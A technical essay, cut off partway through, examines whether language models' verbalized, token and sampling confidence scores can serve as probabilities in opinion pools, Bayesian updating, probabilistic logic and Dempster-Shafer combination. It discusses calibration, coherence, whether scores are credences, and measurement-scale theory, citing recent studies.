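# Are Numerical Confidence Scores from Language Models Meaningful Inputs to Formal Aggregation?

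## What a confidence score is and what aggregation needs from it

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100, that a developer gets from a language model as a measure of how likely a claim or an answer is to be true. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to show and which to pass to a human. Many systems also combine scores from several models, or from one model about several claims, into a single probability. Most of the formal methods for doing this are decades older than language models, and all of them depend on assumptions about what their inputs mean.

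Suppose a system asks two language models whether a certain drug interacts with alcohol. One model gives the claim a score of 0.3, the other gives it 0.8, and the system has to act on a single number. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) applied the common formulas to these two scores and got results from 0.55 to 0.86. Each formula is correct under certain conditions. Averaging is correct if the claim has two equally likely readings and each model judged one of them. Multiplying the odds is correct if each model saw separate evidence and both started from the same prior probability (the probability before any evidence). The scores alone don't show which conditions hold, so whoever builds the system has to know where the scores came from.

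### Three ways to get a number

The most direct way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. A common prompt, also used by Kim and Kang (2026) in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asks for the model's best guess and a probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right. If the model writes "0.85" after its guess, that is a verbalized score. The model generates it like any other text, and the system then parses it as a number. The idea goes back at least to 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to append a probability to each answer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), their training target was the model's actual accuracy on groups of similar questions. Most later systems skip the training and rely on the prompt.

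A token score comes from the probabilities that a model computes for its next token (a word or a piece of one) before it writes anything. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show the model a question and a proposed answer and add: "Is the proposed answer correct? Respond with a single word: True or False." They then read off the probabilities of the two words and compute

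score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

If "True" has probability 0.60 and "False" 0.15, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, which ignores the 0.25 assigned to other tokens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this check P(True) and uses it to have models evaluate their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Other token scores use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer itself. Kim and Kang take their geometric mean, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. That score measures how readily the model produces those words after that particular text, which is not obviously the same as how likely the answer is to be true.

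A sampling score requires no access to the model's internals. The system asks the model the same question repeatedly, with random word choice switched on, and counts how often each answer appears. If the most frequent answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, its score is 0.6, in an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). Answers with the same meaning, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", must be counted together. Matta and colleagues draw 16 samples and have a language model sort them by meaning, so sorting mistakes change the score.

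These three kinds cover most of what people use. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 widely used methods and sorted them into 10 based on tokens, 13 based on consistency between samples and 4 verbalized ones. The choice often depends on access. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that many companies do not publish their models' token probabilities, so users have to sample several answers or ask the model for its confidence. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, conclude that a language model "has no single probability for an answer". Some recent products try to avoid this problem. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability as its native output instead of text, though that probability still has to meet the conditions of the next calculation.

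### Calibration, discrimination and coherence

Researchers judge scores by three properties that are easy to confuse. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is the tendency of correct answers to get higher scores than wrong ones. Scores for logically related claims are coherent if at least one probability distribution could have produced all of them. Researchers need to know which answers are correct to measure calibration and discrimination, but not to check coherence, which depends only on the scores and the logical relations between the claims.

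The usual metrics are these:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score, often ten, and averages the gap between mean score and share correct, weighting each bin by its size. A variant, RMSCE, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
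- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. It runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for a perfect ranking.

ECE evaluates scores as probabilities, while AUROC depends only on their order. Halving a set of well-calibrated scores therefore leaves AUROC unchanged but makes the scores poorly calibrated.

Calibration gets most of the attention, but Matta and colleagues show why it is not enough with the example of a model that gives every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. If 70% of the claims in a batch are true and the model answers "true" to all of them with a score of 0.7, its ECE is zero. However, its AUROC is 0.5, its Brier score is a mediocre 0.21, and the confidence score carries no information about any particular claim.

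The problem grows when a system combines the scores. Suppose two such models judge the same batch and the system multiplies their odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1−p). Each model gives odds of 7 to 3, so the product is 49 to 9, and the system assigns every claim a probability of 0.84, although only 70% of the claims are true. The output is miscalibrated even though both inputs were perfectly calibrated, because multiplying the odds counted the same base rate twice. A blog post, *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), points out that acting on a calibrated prediction is guaranteed to be safe only if the decision-maker has no other information. An aggregator always has other information, because it also receives the other scores.

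Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Suppose the model that always reports 0.7 answers equal numbers of geography and medical questions, and gets 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the medical ones right. It is calibrated on the whole set but off by 0.2 on each subject. A hospital should worry about this kind of miscalibration within a subject. Matta and colleagues make the same point using only the questions the model got wrong. That example seems less convincing, because even an ideal forecaster looks miscalibrated on its own mistakes.

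Confidence scores can be incoherent even when they look well calibrated. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, which sum to 1.3 instead of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts both. Someone who treated the scores as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it is false, losing 30 cents either way (a "Dutch book"). A calibration test can miss this because it averages over many claims, each stated in only one form. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives 0.9 to each claim and 0.1 to its negation, and is right half the time, is coherent but badly overconfident.

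### The methods that consume the scores

A formal uncertainty calculus is a set of rules for combining simple judgments of uncertainty into complex ones. Shafer and Tversky, in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, hold that a theory of probability needs a scale of canonical examples as well as a calculus. These are cases where everyone agrees on the degree of probability, such as the 0.3 probability of drawing a red ball from an urn in which three of the ten balls are red. People assign a number by matching their evidence against the examples. One has to find out whether a language model's 0.3 corresponds to the urn example in any sense.

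Opinion pools and Bayesian updating are two of the four families of aggregation methods that matter here. Opinion pools combine several probabilities for one claim into one, for instance by averaging. Bayesian updating starts from a prior and revises it with each piece of evidence. It is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds 0, 0.8 has 1.39 and 0.3 has −0.85. The same change in probability moves the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04, and a score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. A model that often outputs 0.99 is therefore making very strong claims, whether or not anything in it justifies them.

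Probabilistic logic attaches probabilities to elementary facts and computes the probability of any logical combination of them. Dempster-Shafer theory distributes belief mass over sets of possibilities, including the whole set, so a source can support a claim to degree 0.8 and leave the other 0.2 uncommitted instead of counting it against the claim. Pearl, in *Uncertainty in AI Systems*, placed the theory in a "neo-calculist" school, which considered the probability calculus inadequate and invented new calculi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Prominent Approaches for Representing Uncertain Inferences* describes the theory as formally more general than probability, with ordinary probability functions as a special case.

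These are working components of current systems. *OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for queries such as "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". A language model splits the query into elementary conditions. For each candidate, a model supplies a True/False token score for every condition, and these scores enter ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, as prior probabilities. Suppose a candidate scores 0.9 for being a museum, 0.8 for Paris, 0.1 for Amsterdam and 0.3 for being an art museum. ProbLog treats the conditions as independent, so "Paris or Amsterdam" gets 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the whole query gets 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.7, or about 0.52. But a museum building can't be in both cities, so the two city probabilities should be added, which gives 0.9 for "Paris or Amsterdam" and about 0.57 for the whole query.

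Hoveyda and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their system, OrLog, are not "probabilities in the strict axiomatic sense". On 1,727 test queries, with Llama-3.3-70B and the better of two search engines, OrLog put a correct result first for 30.8% of queries when the model could read a description of each candidate, compared with 26.3% when the same model judged the whole query directly. When the model had only the candidates' names, OrLog did worse than direct judgment, at 16.1% against 19.2%. Hoveyda and colleagues attribute the drop to poorly calibrated scores, which is plausible, but their evaluation measures rankings, not calibration. For the same reason, the better result with descriptions doesn't show that the computed probabilities are right, since a ranking can improve even if none of them is.

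Checking the probabilities can reveal poor calibration. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score each paragraph of facts in 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, then fed the scores into a pipeline with Bayesian odds and Dempster-Shafer combination to predict whether the court found a violation. For Claude, ECE rose from 0.158 for the model's own overall estimate to 0.457 after the pipeline. A plain average of the same paragraph scores had an ECE of 0.160, so the scores were usable and the pipeline's calculations caused the increase. Saka attributes the increase to a mismatched prior, because the formula used the training data's base rate of 89.8% violations, while the test sample was evenly split between violations and non-violations.

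### Five premises

Designers who put confidence scores into a formal method rarely write down the argument for doing so. The argument has five premises.

1. The score refers to a definite claim and a definite quantity. A score of 0.7 on the answer "false" amounts to 0.3 on the claim, and a system that mixes the two conventions is pooling different things. Kim and Kang make a version of this their basic rule: the scores under comparison and the record of correctness must all concern the same answer to the same question. The quantity matters as much as the claim. Tammet and colleagues separate the probability of an outcome given some evidence from the probability of one event that could bring it about, and both from the strength of the evidence.

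2. The scale supports the arithmetic. Saka asked the models for a "violation-leaning score", on which 0.5 would naturally mean neutral. The Bayesian formula compares each score with the base rate of 0.898, so a single paragraph at 0.5 cuts the odds of a violation roughly ninefold.

3. The score does not change with irrelevant wording. Formal theories of belief are about propositions, and most of them require the same attitude toward any two logically equivalent sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls this very strict, since it amounts to assuming that a rational agent sees every logical consequence. No human meets that standard. The premise here is milder and asks only that an obvious paraphrase leave the number alone.

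4. Scores for related claims fit together. This is coherence, and it covers more than negation: a claim that follows from another must score at least as high.

5. The designer knows how the sources are related. If two models each give 0.8 from independent evidence and an even prior, the combined probability is 0.94. If both learned the same thing from the same web page, it is still 0.8.

Few methods need all five premises. A system that only sends its least confident answers to a human needs a usable ranking, so any scale that preserves the order will do. Averaging several scores for one isolated claim doesn't require the fourth premise. Dempster-Shafer theory does not require support for a claim and for its negation to sum to 1, although its standard rule of combination relies heavily on the sources being independent. A method can even do without the fifth premise if it gives a range instead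 of a single answer. For example, when the relationship between two events is unknown, the probability that at least one occurs lies between the larger of their probabilities and their sum (or 1, if the sum is greater). Probabilistic logic of the kind in OrLog needs all five premises if its outputs are to be probabilities and not just a ranking, because it multiplies scores for different claims, each from its own prompt, on the assumption that they are independent.

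## Whether the score reports a degree of belief

None of the five premises mentions belief, but several of the formal methods came from theories about how a rational person's beliefs fit together. The numbers in those theories are credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, expressed from 0 to 1. If a model's 0.7 were a credence, a designer would have some reason to expect it to behave as the theories require. Otherwise, the designer needs separate evidence for each premise.

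### What makes a number a credence

Philosophers usually identify credences by the roles they play. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The credence also guides her actions. Together with how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying an umbrella, it determines whether she takes one. And it responds to evidence, so it drops when the sky clears.

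Mentalists and behaviourists disagree about what underlies these roles. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that cause behaviour, while behaviourists treat a credence as a construct that an observer derives from consistent choices. For language models, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A single verbal report can't establish all of them.

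Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the claim that a drug interacts with alcohol. That number could be any of these:

- **A credence.** Some internal state of the model plays the roles above, and the number is its value.
- **A report of a credence.** The text describes such a state, possibly badly. Credence and report differ even in subject matter. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) discusses Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived. Her credence is about the package, while a belief about her own confidence is about her mind.
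- **A prediction of the next word.** "0.7" is a likely continuation, given how people write about drugs and confidence.
- **An estimate of how often the model is right.** About 70% of its answers to questions like this one are correct, which could be true even if nothing in the model bears on this particular drug.

Matta and colleagues define a model's confidence function as its credence that an answer is correct, and treat every score we can obtain as an estimator of that function. This usefully separates the credence from its measurement, but it doesn't establish that the model has a credence to estimate.

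### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street's first claim, the semantic one, is that researchers who write "the model is 75% confident" generally mean it literally. They consider two other readings. The phrase could be shorthand for token probabilities, but those concern which token comes next, while researchers attribute confidence in claims about subjects such as films and medicine. Or researchers could be eliciting useful numbers without supposing that the model has any belief. That reading fits badly with the stated aim of much of this research, which is to make models honest about their internal states, and with a warning from some of the same researchers that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

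The metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street set aside what models write about themselves, because training teaches them to mimic human text. They see more promise in arguing that credences best explain some ability, such as navigating a simulated environment and then describing its layout. But learned statistical patterns in language might explain that ability too. Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. This shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that they contain a degree of confidence for each proposition.

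The epistemic claim, that the usual methods may not measure models' credences even if models have them, matters most for aggregation. If it is right, a statement like "the model has credence 0.75 in this claim" could be false even if the model has some credence in the claim. One objection is that a verbalized score is randomly sampled, so another sample might have given a different number. This seems the weakest of the objections, since a noisy score can still be a measurement, and Keeling and Street allow that the distribution of many reports might be informative.

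Their objection to token scores is more fundamental. Models assign output probabilities to tokens, but credences are in propositions, so a researcher needs a principle that links the two. The probability of "Yes" alone is not enough, because "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total for affirmative and negative tokens, as the True/False formula does, fixes this but ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which also express attitudes to the claim. There is no obvious rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". A prompt that permits only two words makes this problem less pressing in practice, but it doesn't address their last point, that equivalent questions get different probabilities and there is no principled way to choose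 one of them as the credence.

### What repeated answers measure

A sampling score depends partly on settings the user chooses, which can't be part of the model's credence. Before a model draws a token, the software divides the raw token scores by a number called the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the first answer's probability rises to 0.94, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.67. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. If the software keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds 0.75, the first answer comes up every time and its sampling score is 1. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and discarding no tokens. They add that even then, no known mechanism guarantees that the spread of answers reflects a credence.

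Anyone who uses a sampling score assumes that the spread of answers equals uncertainty about the world. The best evidence for this is in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions when the score comes from sampled answers grouped by meaning.

But the assumption can fail on a single question. A model whose training text nearly always repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains might give that figure all twenty times it is asked. Its sampling score would be 1, the answer would be wrong, and drawing more samples would not help. Conversely, a model asked twenty times to name a city in France might name twenty different cities, each with a score of 0.05 and all correct. A model can be well calibrated on average and still hold a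 few misconceptions like the one about brains, but a fact-checking system would receive the very questions on which misconceptions are common.

### Goldstein's argument that models can't be coherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein makes the stronger claim that models of this kind can't in general give coherent probabilities, however large they become. The argument has three premises.

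1. A language model produces text from a probability distribution over next words, either by taking the likeliest word or by drawing at random.
2. The distribution is semantically coherent, meaning that the probabilities of different sentences derive from one set of probabilities for the propositions they express.
3. When someone asks how likely a claim is, the model spreads its probability over several numbers, and no single view of the likelihoods gets more than half.

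Goldstein's example has two incompatible claims, A and B, which could be victories for two candidates in one election. The model's probabilities come from three views of the race:

| View | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, but the model's most likely answers are not coherent together. Its most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, both from P1. For "A or B", P2 and P3 both give 30% and have a combined weight of 0.6, so the model's most likely answer is 30%, where coherence requires 70%. If the model traded bets that pay $100 at these prices, it would buy A for $30, buy B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whoever wins. A person with the same uncertainty would average the views by weight and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up. Drawing the model's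 answers at random adds another inconsistency, because the same question can then get different answers.

The first premise is true of the model but not of every system that uses the model. A system could ask the model each question many times and average the numbers. In Goldstein's example, the averages would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, the same numbers the person gives, because a weighted average of coherent views is coherent. So if the other premises hold, the argument applies to a single verbalized score but not to the average of many.

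Goldstein presents the second premise as a requirement of ideal rationality, not a description of current models. Some models trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was, although this failure was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3. Without semantic coherence the proof fails, but the outputs would still be coherent only if the model departed from the premise in a very particular way, and Goldstein argues that this would make it worse at predicting text.

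Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A model always leaves some probability for other strings, so the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1. Their proof concerns string probabilities, so it is relevant to token scores, though dividing by the total for "True" and "False" makes the two scores add up to 1 within one prompt. The proof doesn't apply to verbalized scores, because a model can still write 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation.

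The third premise is an empirical matter. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis five times per case, and the answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. The answers do vary, but the example also requires the less likely views to agree about "A or B" while disagreeing about A and about B, which variation alone doesn't guarantee. Goldstein defends the premise by pointing out that training text about likelihoods is as varied as text about anything else. This defense seems most convincing for base models, because later training on preferred answers might well concentrate the probability on one number.

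Models that reason before answering are a harder case for Goldstein's argument. Such a model can write out the three views and average them, as the person does. Goldstein concedes that coherence is possible in principle within one conversation, because a model whose earlier answers of 30% and 40% are in the conversation can continue with 70%. Written reasoning plausibly makes this possible too. But many systems send each claim in a separate prompt, and the reasoning may then start from a different view each time. Incoherence is therefore no longer guaranteed when a model reasons, but it is still possible. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes bets and trades that researchers built to extract money from models, and that succeeded. It also reports that interventions can reduce such violations of coherence, and that an earlier study found smaller ones in later generations of models. Goldstein's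 argument can't be used to predict how large the violations will be in any given model.

### Where verbalized scores come from

Goldstein accepts that a model might contain coherent probabilities that its text doesn't show. He doubts that they would be beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce coherent choices. Researchers have since looked inside models for the signals behind verbalized scores and examined whether those signals affect choices.

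Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model computes its confidence only on request or already as it finishes an answer. They worked mainly with trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When they replaced the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the request for a rating, with activations from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. With a very short prompt, blocking the flow of information from that line break to the point where the model writes its rating changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the direct flow from the question and answer to that point had no more effect than a control.

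Token probabilities for the answer explained 10% of the variation in verbalized scores, and activations at the line break explained 38%. So a verbalized score, though a next-word prediction like all model output, depends on a stored evaluation of the answer. The experiments don't establish what that evaluation is about.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence guides its actions. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them, and its token scores from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on better than question difficulty did. They also added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the strongest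 low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this something is confidence. The researchers found the direction by comparing cases where the best answer far outscored the abstain option with cases where it barely did, so the direction may partly encode the tendency to abstain.

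### Commitment and correctness

If a verbalized score reports how likely an answer is to be correct, it should predict correctness at least about as well as it predicts anything else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or withheld it. Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the scores predicted correctness and how well they predicted the decision to commit.

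Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, verbalized scores predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. For token scores, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. In the four models without reasoning, verbalized scores had an AUROC for correctness between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token scores. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on a hard multiple-choice test.

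A difference like this could arise even if the score were a real estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its estimate passes some threshold, the estimate will predict the decision better than the truth. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from the verbalized scores everything the token scores could account for. What remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). Probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer also predicted the later decision better than correctness, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.66.

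The reasoning models showed a difference in the same direction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Checking against token scores is less informative for these models, because much of their uncertainty lies in the reasoning rather than the final token. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, the verbalized score predicted correctness better than the token score.

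Kumaran concludes that a verbalized score is mainly a sign of readiness to commit, but accepts that it may still count as confidence. Such a score can still be a credence, because credences guide action. A mistaken belief also predicts what someone will do without predicting what is true, as when a person who is certain of the 10% myth commits to it. For aggregation, it hardly matters whether the extra component is mistaken belief or willingness to answer, because in both cases part of the score varies with something other than whether the answer is correct.

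### Stated probabilities and medical choices

Yamin and colleagues compared stated probabilities with choices more directly. In one prompt they asked for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another they asked for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, knowing whether the patient has the condition should not help predict the decision once that probability is known. But if a model gives many patients a probability of 0.4 and diagnoses the condition more often in those who have it, its decisions must draw on information that the 0.4 leaves out. The test requires no assumption about how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms.

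The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout. Each model saw 200 cases per task, five times each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, but the size of the failure varied, with knowledge of the true condition improving predictions of the decision by 0% to 23%. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the improvement ranged from 0.2% to 11.5% and was smaller on every task than for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A second test was whether a higher stated probability makes "yes" more likely relative to "no". It did in 15 of the 16 combinations. Comparisons that involved deferring failed more often.

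Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are often close to sufficient for explaining a model's decisions, but not fully sufficient. Part of the shortfall may be noise. A doctor who always acted on her true credence but reported it with a random error of about 0.1 would also fail the first test, because her decisions would follow the credence and not the report. The results therefore rule out that a single stated number is the model's belief, but it could still be a noisy report of that belief. Averaging the five repetitions before running the test would help show whether noise explains the shortfall.

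*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a single hidden number that many different prompts measure with error, and tests how well that number predicts a model's responses. By this standard, verbalized probabilities are relatively good measurements, especially in highly capable models.

### An instrument instead of a believer

An aggregator may not need its inputs to be beliefs. A forecaster can combine the readings of ten thermometers, even though thermometers have no beliefs. Keeling and Street deny that researchers mean scores in this sense, on the evidence that researchers want honest models. But someone who builds a drug-safety tool may only want scores that match outcomes. Human beliefs don't provide a clear standard either. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member objects to the word "beliefs" for language models,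 and the speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are, or that they are consistent.

On this view, a score estimates how often the model is right, and the designer has to show that the estimate is good for the questions at hand. The commitment study then compares the quality of two kinds of score, and token scores are better for the models without reasoning. A score with an AUROC of 0.51 is nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, whatever it reflects about the model's state of mind.

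This reply drops one of the five premises, coherence. Instrument readings don't have to be coherent the way a rational believer's credences do, so a method that has learned from past outcomes how to interpret scores for a claim and its negation can use both even if they sum to 1.3. The reply also relaxes the requirement about wording, since a score may change with the prompt as long as the system always uses the prompt with which someone checked the scores. The other premises remain, though the score now refers to a success rate on a stated kind of question. The reply doesn't help a system like OrLog, whose outputs are probabilities only if all five premises hold.

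## What kind of scale the score is on

Someone who uses confidence scores as instrument readings still has to know which calculations are valid for those readings. If one city is at 20°C and another at 10°C, the first is hotter but not twice as hot, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Measurement theory studies which calculations are valid for a given set of numbers. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that quantitative risk analysis needs variables of a known scale type, and that AI evaluation rarely draws on this theory.

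### Four types of scale

The psychologist Stanley Stevens proposed the usual classification of scales in 1946. It sorts them by how much someone could change the numbers and still represent the same facts equally well.

| Scale | Permissible change | Example | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, 1 to 10 | Which of two things has more |
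| Interval | Multiply by a positive number and add any number | Temperature in °C | Comparing differences |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length | Comparing ratios |
| Absolute | None | Probability | The numbers themselves |

Stevens's list did not include the absolute scale, but Narens and Luce (1986) include it in their longer list in *Measurement*. On this theory, a statement about a quantity is meaningful only if no permissible change affects whether it is true. For example, Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, compares two statements about height. "Ada is more than twice as tall as Boris" is meaningful because its truth is the same in inches and centimetres, whereas "Ada is three taller than Boris" is not, because its truth depends on the unit.

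A probability scale allows no transformation. It assigns numbers from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for likelier events, and if two events can't happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Doubling every probability would give a certain event a probability of 2. Squaring keeps 0 and 1 in place and preserves the order, but it gives heads and tails 0.25 each, which sum to 0.5 even though one of them has to come up. A good ranking therefore isn't enough to justify using a score as a probability, and AUROC can't provide the rest of the justification because it depends only on the order.

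### What an average assumes

Suppose two models score two claims. Both give claim A 0.60, while one gives claim B 0.95 and the other gives it 0.30. B has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.600. If we take the square root of every score, every ranking is preserved, but A now has the higher average, 0.775 to 0.761. Converting the original scores to log-odds also preserves the rankings, and puts B ahead again, 1.05 to 0.41. If the scores are only ordinal, all three versions represent the models' judgments equally well, so it isn't meaningful to say that B has the higher average.

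Averaging scores across models requires a shared unit, so even an interval scale is not always enough. If each model has its own unit, someone could halve the first model's scores and leave the second model's unchanged. A would then average 0.45 and B about 0.39, so the winner would change again.

Some comparisons of average scores hold under any rescaling that preserves order and is applied to both models. If B's scores were 0.95 and 0.70, both would be higher than either of A's, and B would have the higher average after any such rescaling. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the general condition, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. At every level, the share of B's scores at or below that level must be no larger than A's share, and at some level it must be smaller. This condition is strong, but no weaker one guarantees that a comparison of averages holds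 under every order-preserving rescaling.

Statisticians have argued for nearly 80 years about whether they must follow such rules. In Mayo-Wilson's example, a chief executive asks employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men average 3.2 and the women 2.1. Some statisticians would accept a standard test on these averages. Others say that the ratings are only ordinal, so nobody should average them. Mayo-Wilson argues that the test can show that the ratings differ, but that a conclusion about satisfaction needs a further assumption about how ratings relate to attitudes. Confidence scores need a similar assumption. B's average of 0.625 describes what two models wrote, and a system that treats B as more likely to be true on that basis relies on an assumption about how those numbers relate to truth.

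### A few round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) examined how models use the confidence range given in the prompt. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models (Maverick and Scout) and two Qwen3 models. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), 1,319 mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number, from no confidence at the bottom of the range to absolute certainty at the top.

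On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most frequent scores made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of items and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those items.

Using few values is not a problem in itself, since a weather forecaster who only gives probabilities in multiples of 10% can still be well calibrated. But the models' most common scores don't match their accuracy, and the mismatch differs between models, so scores can fail to be ordinal across models even if they are ordinal within each one. Llama 4 Maverick's most common score was 90, and averaged over the three datasets, it was right on 79% of those items, the same accuracy Gemini had at 100. GPT-5.2 was right more often at 95 than Gemini was at 100. A system that pools answers from several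 models and sorts them by score would therefore rank Gemini's 100s above GPT-5.2's 95s, even though GPT-5.2's were right more often.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same clustering. When Qwen3-32B labeled the sentiment of short texts, it used eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. That leaves few places to put a threshold. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left a set that was 97.9% correct. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

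One likely cause is that round numbers are common in training text. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". Dai and Wang also found that, where Maverick writes its score, multiples of five account for 92.4% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens. This fits the explanation, but the model may still have a finer estimate and round it as people do.

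### When the range changes

Dai and Wang tried 13 ranges. Five started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Three ended at 100 but started at 20, 40 or 60. The rest were unusual ranges such as 0–73 and 3–38. To compare scores across ranges, they converted each score to a position between 0 and 1, so 80 on the 60–100 scale became 0.5.

Dai and Wang measured how well the scores separated right from wrong answers with meta-d′, a statistic from research on human confidence. It is the difference between the share of right answers that score above some threshold and the share of wrong answers that do, after each share is converted to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are above the threshold, meta-d′ is about 1. If the shares are equal, it is 0. They then divided meta-d′ by d′, a measure of performance on the task itself, to get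 an efficiency ratio, which is 1 when the confidence scores capture all the available information. Their formula for d′ also uses the confidence scores, which makes the ratio harder to interpret than the usual version, where d′ comes from the answers.

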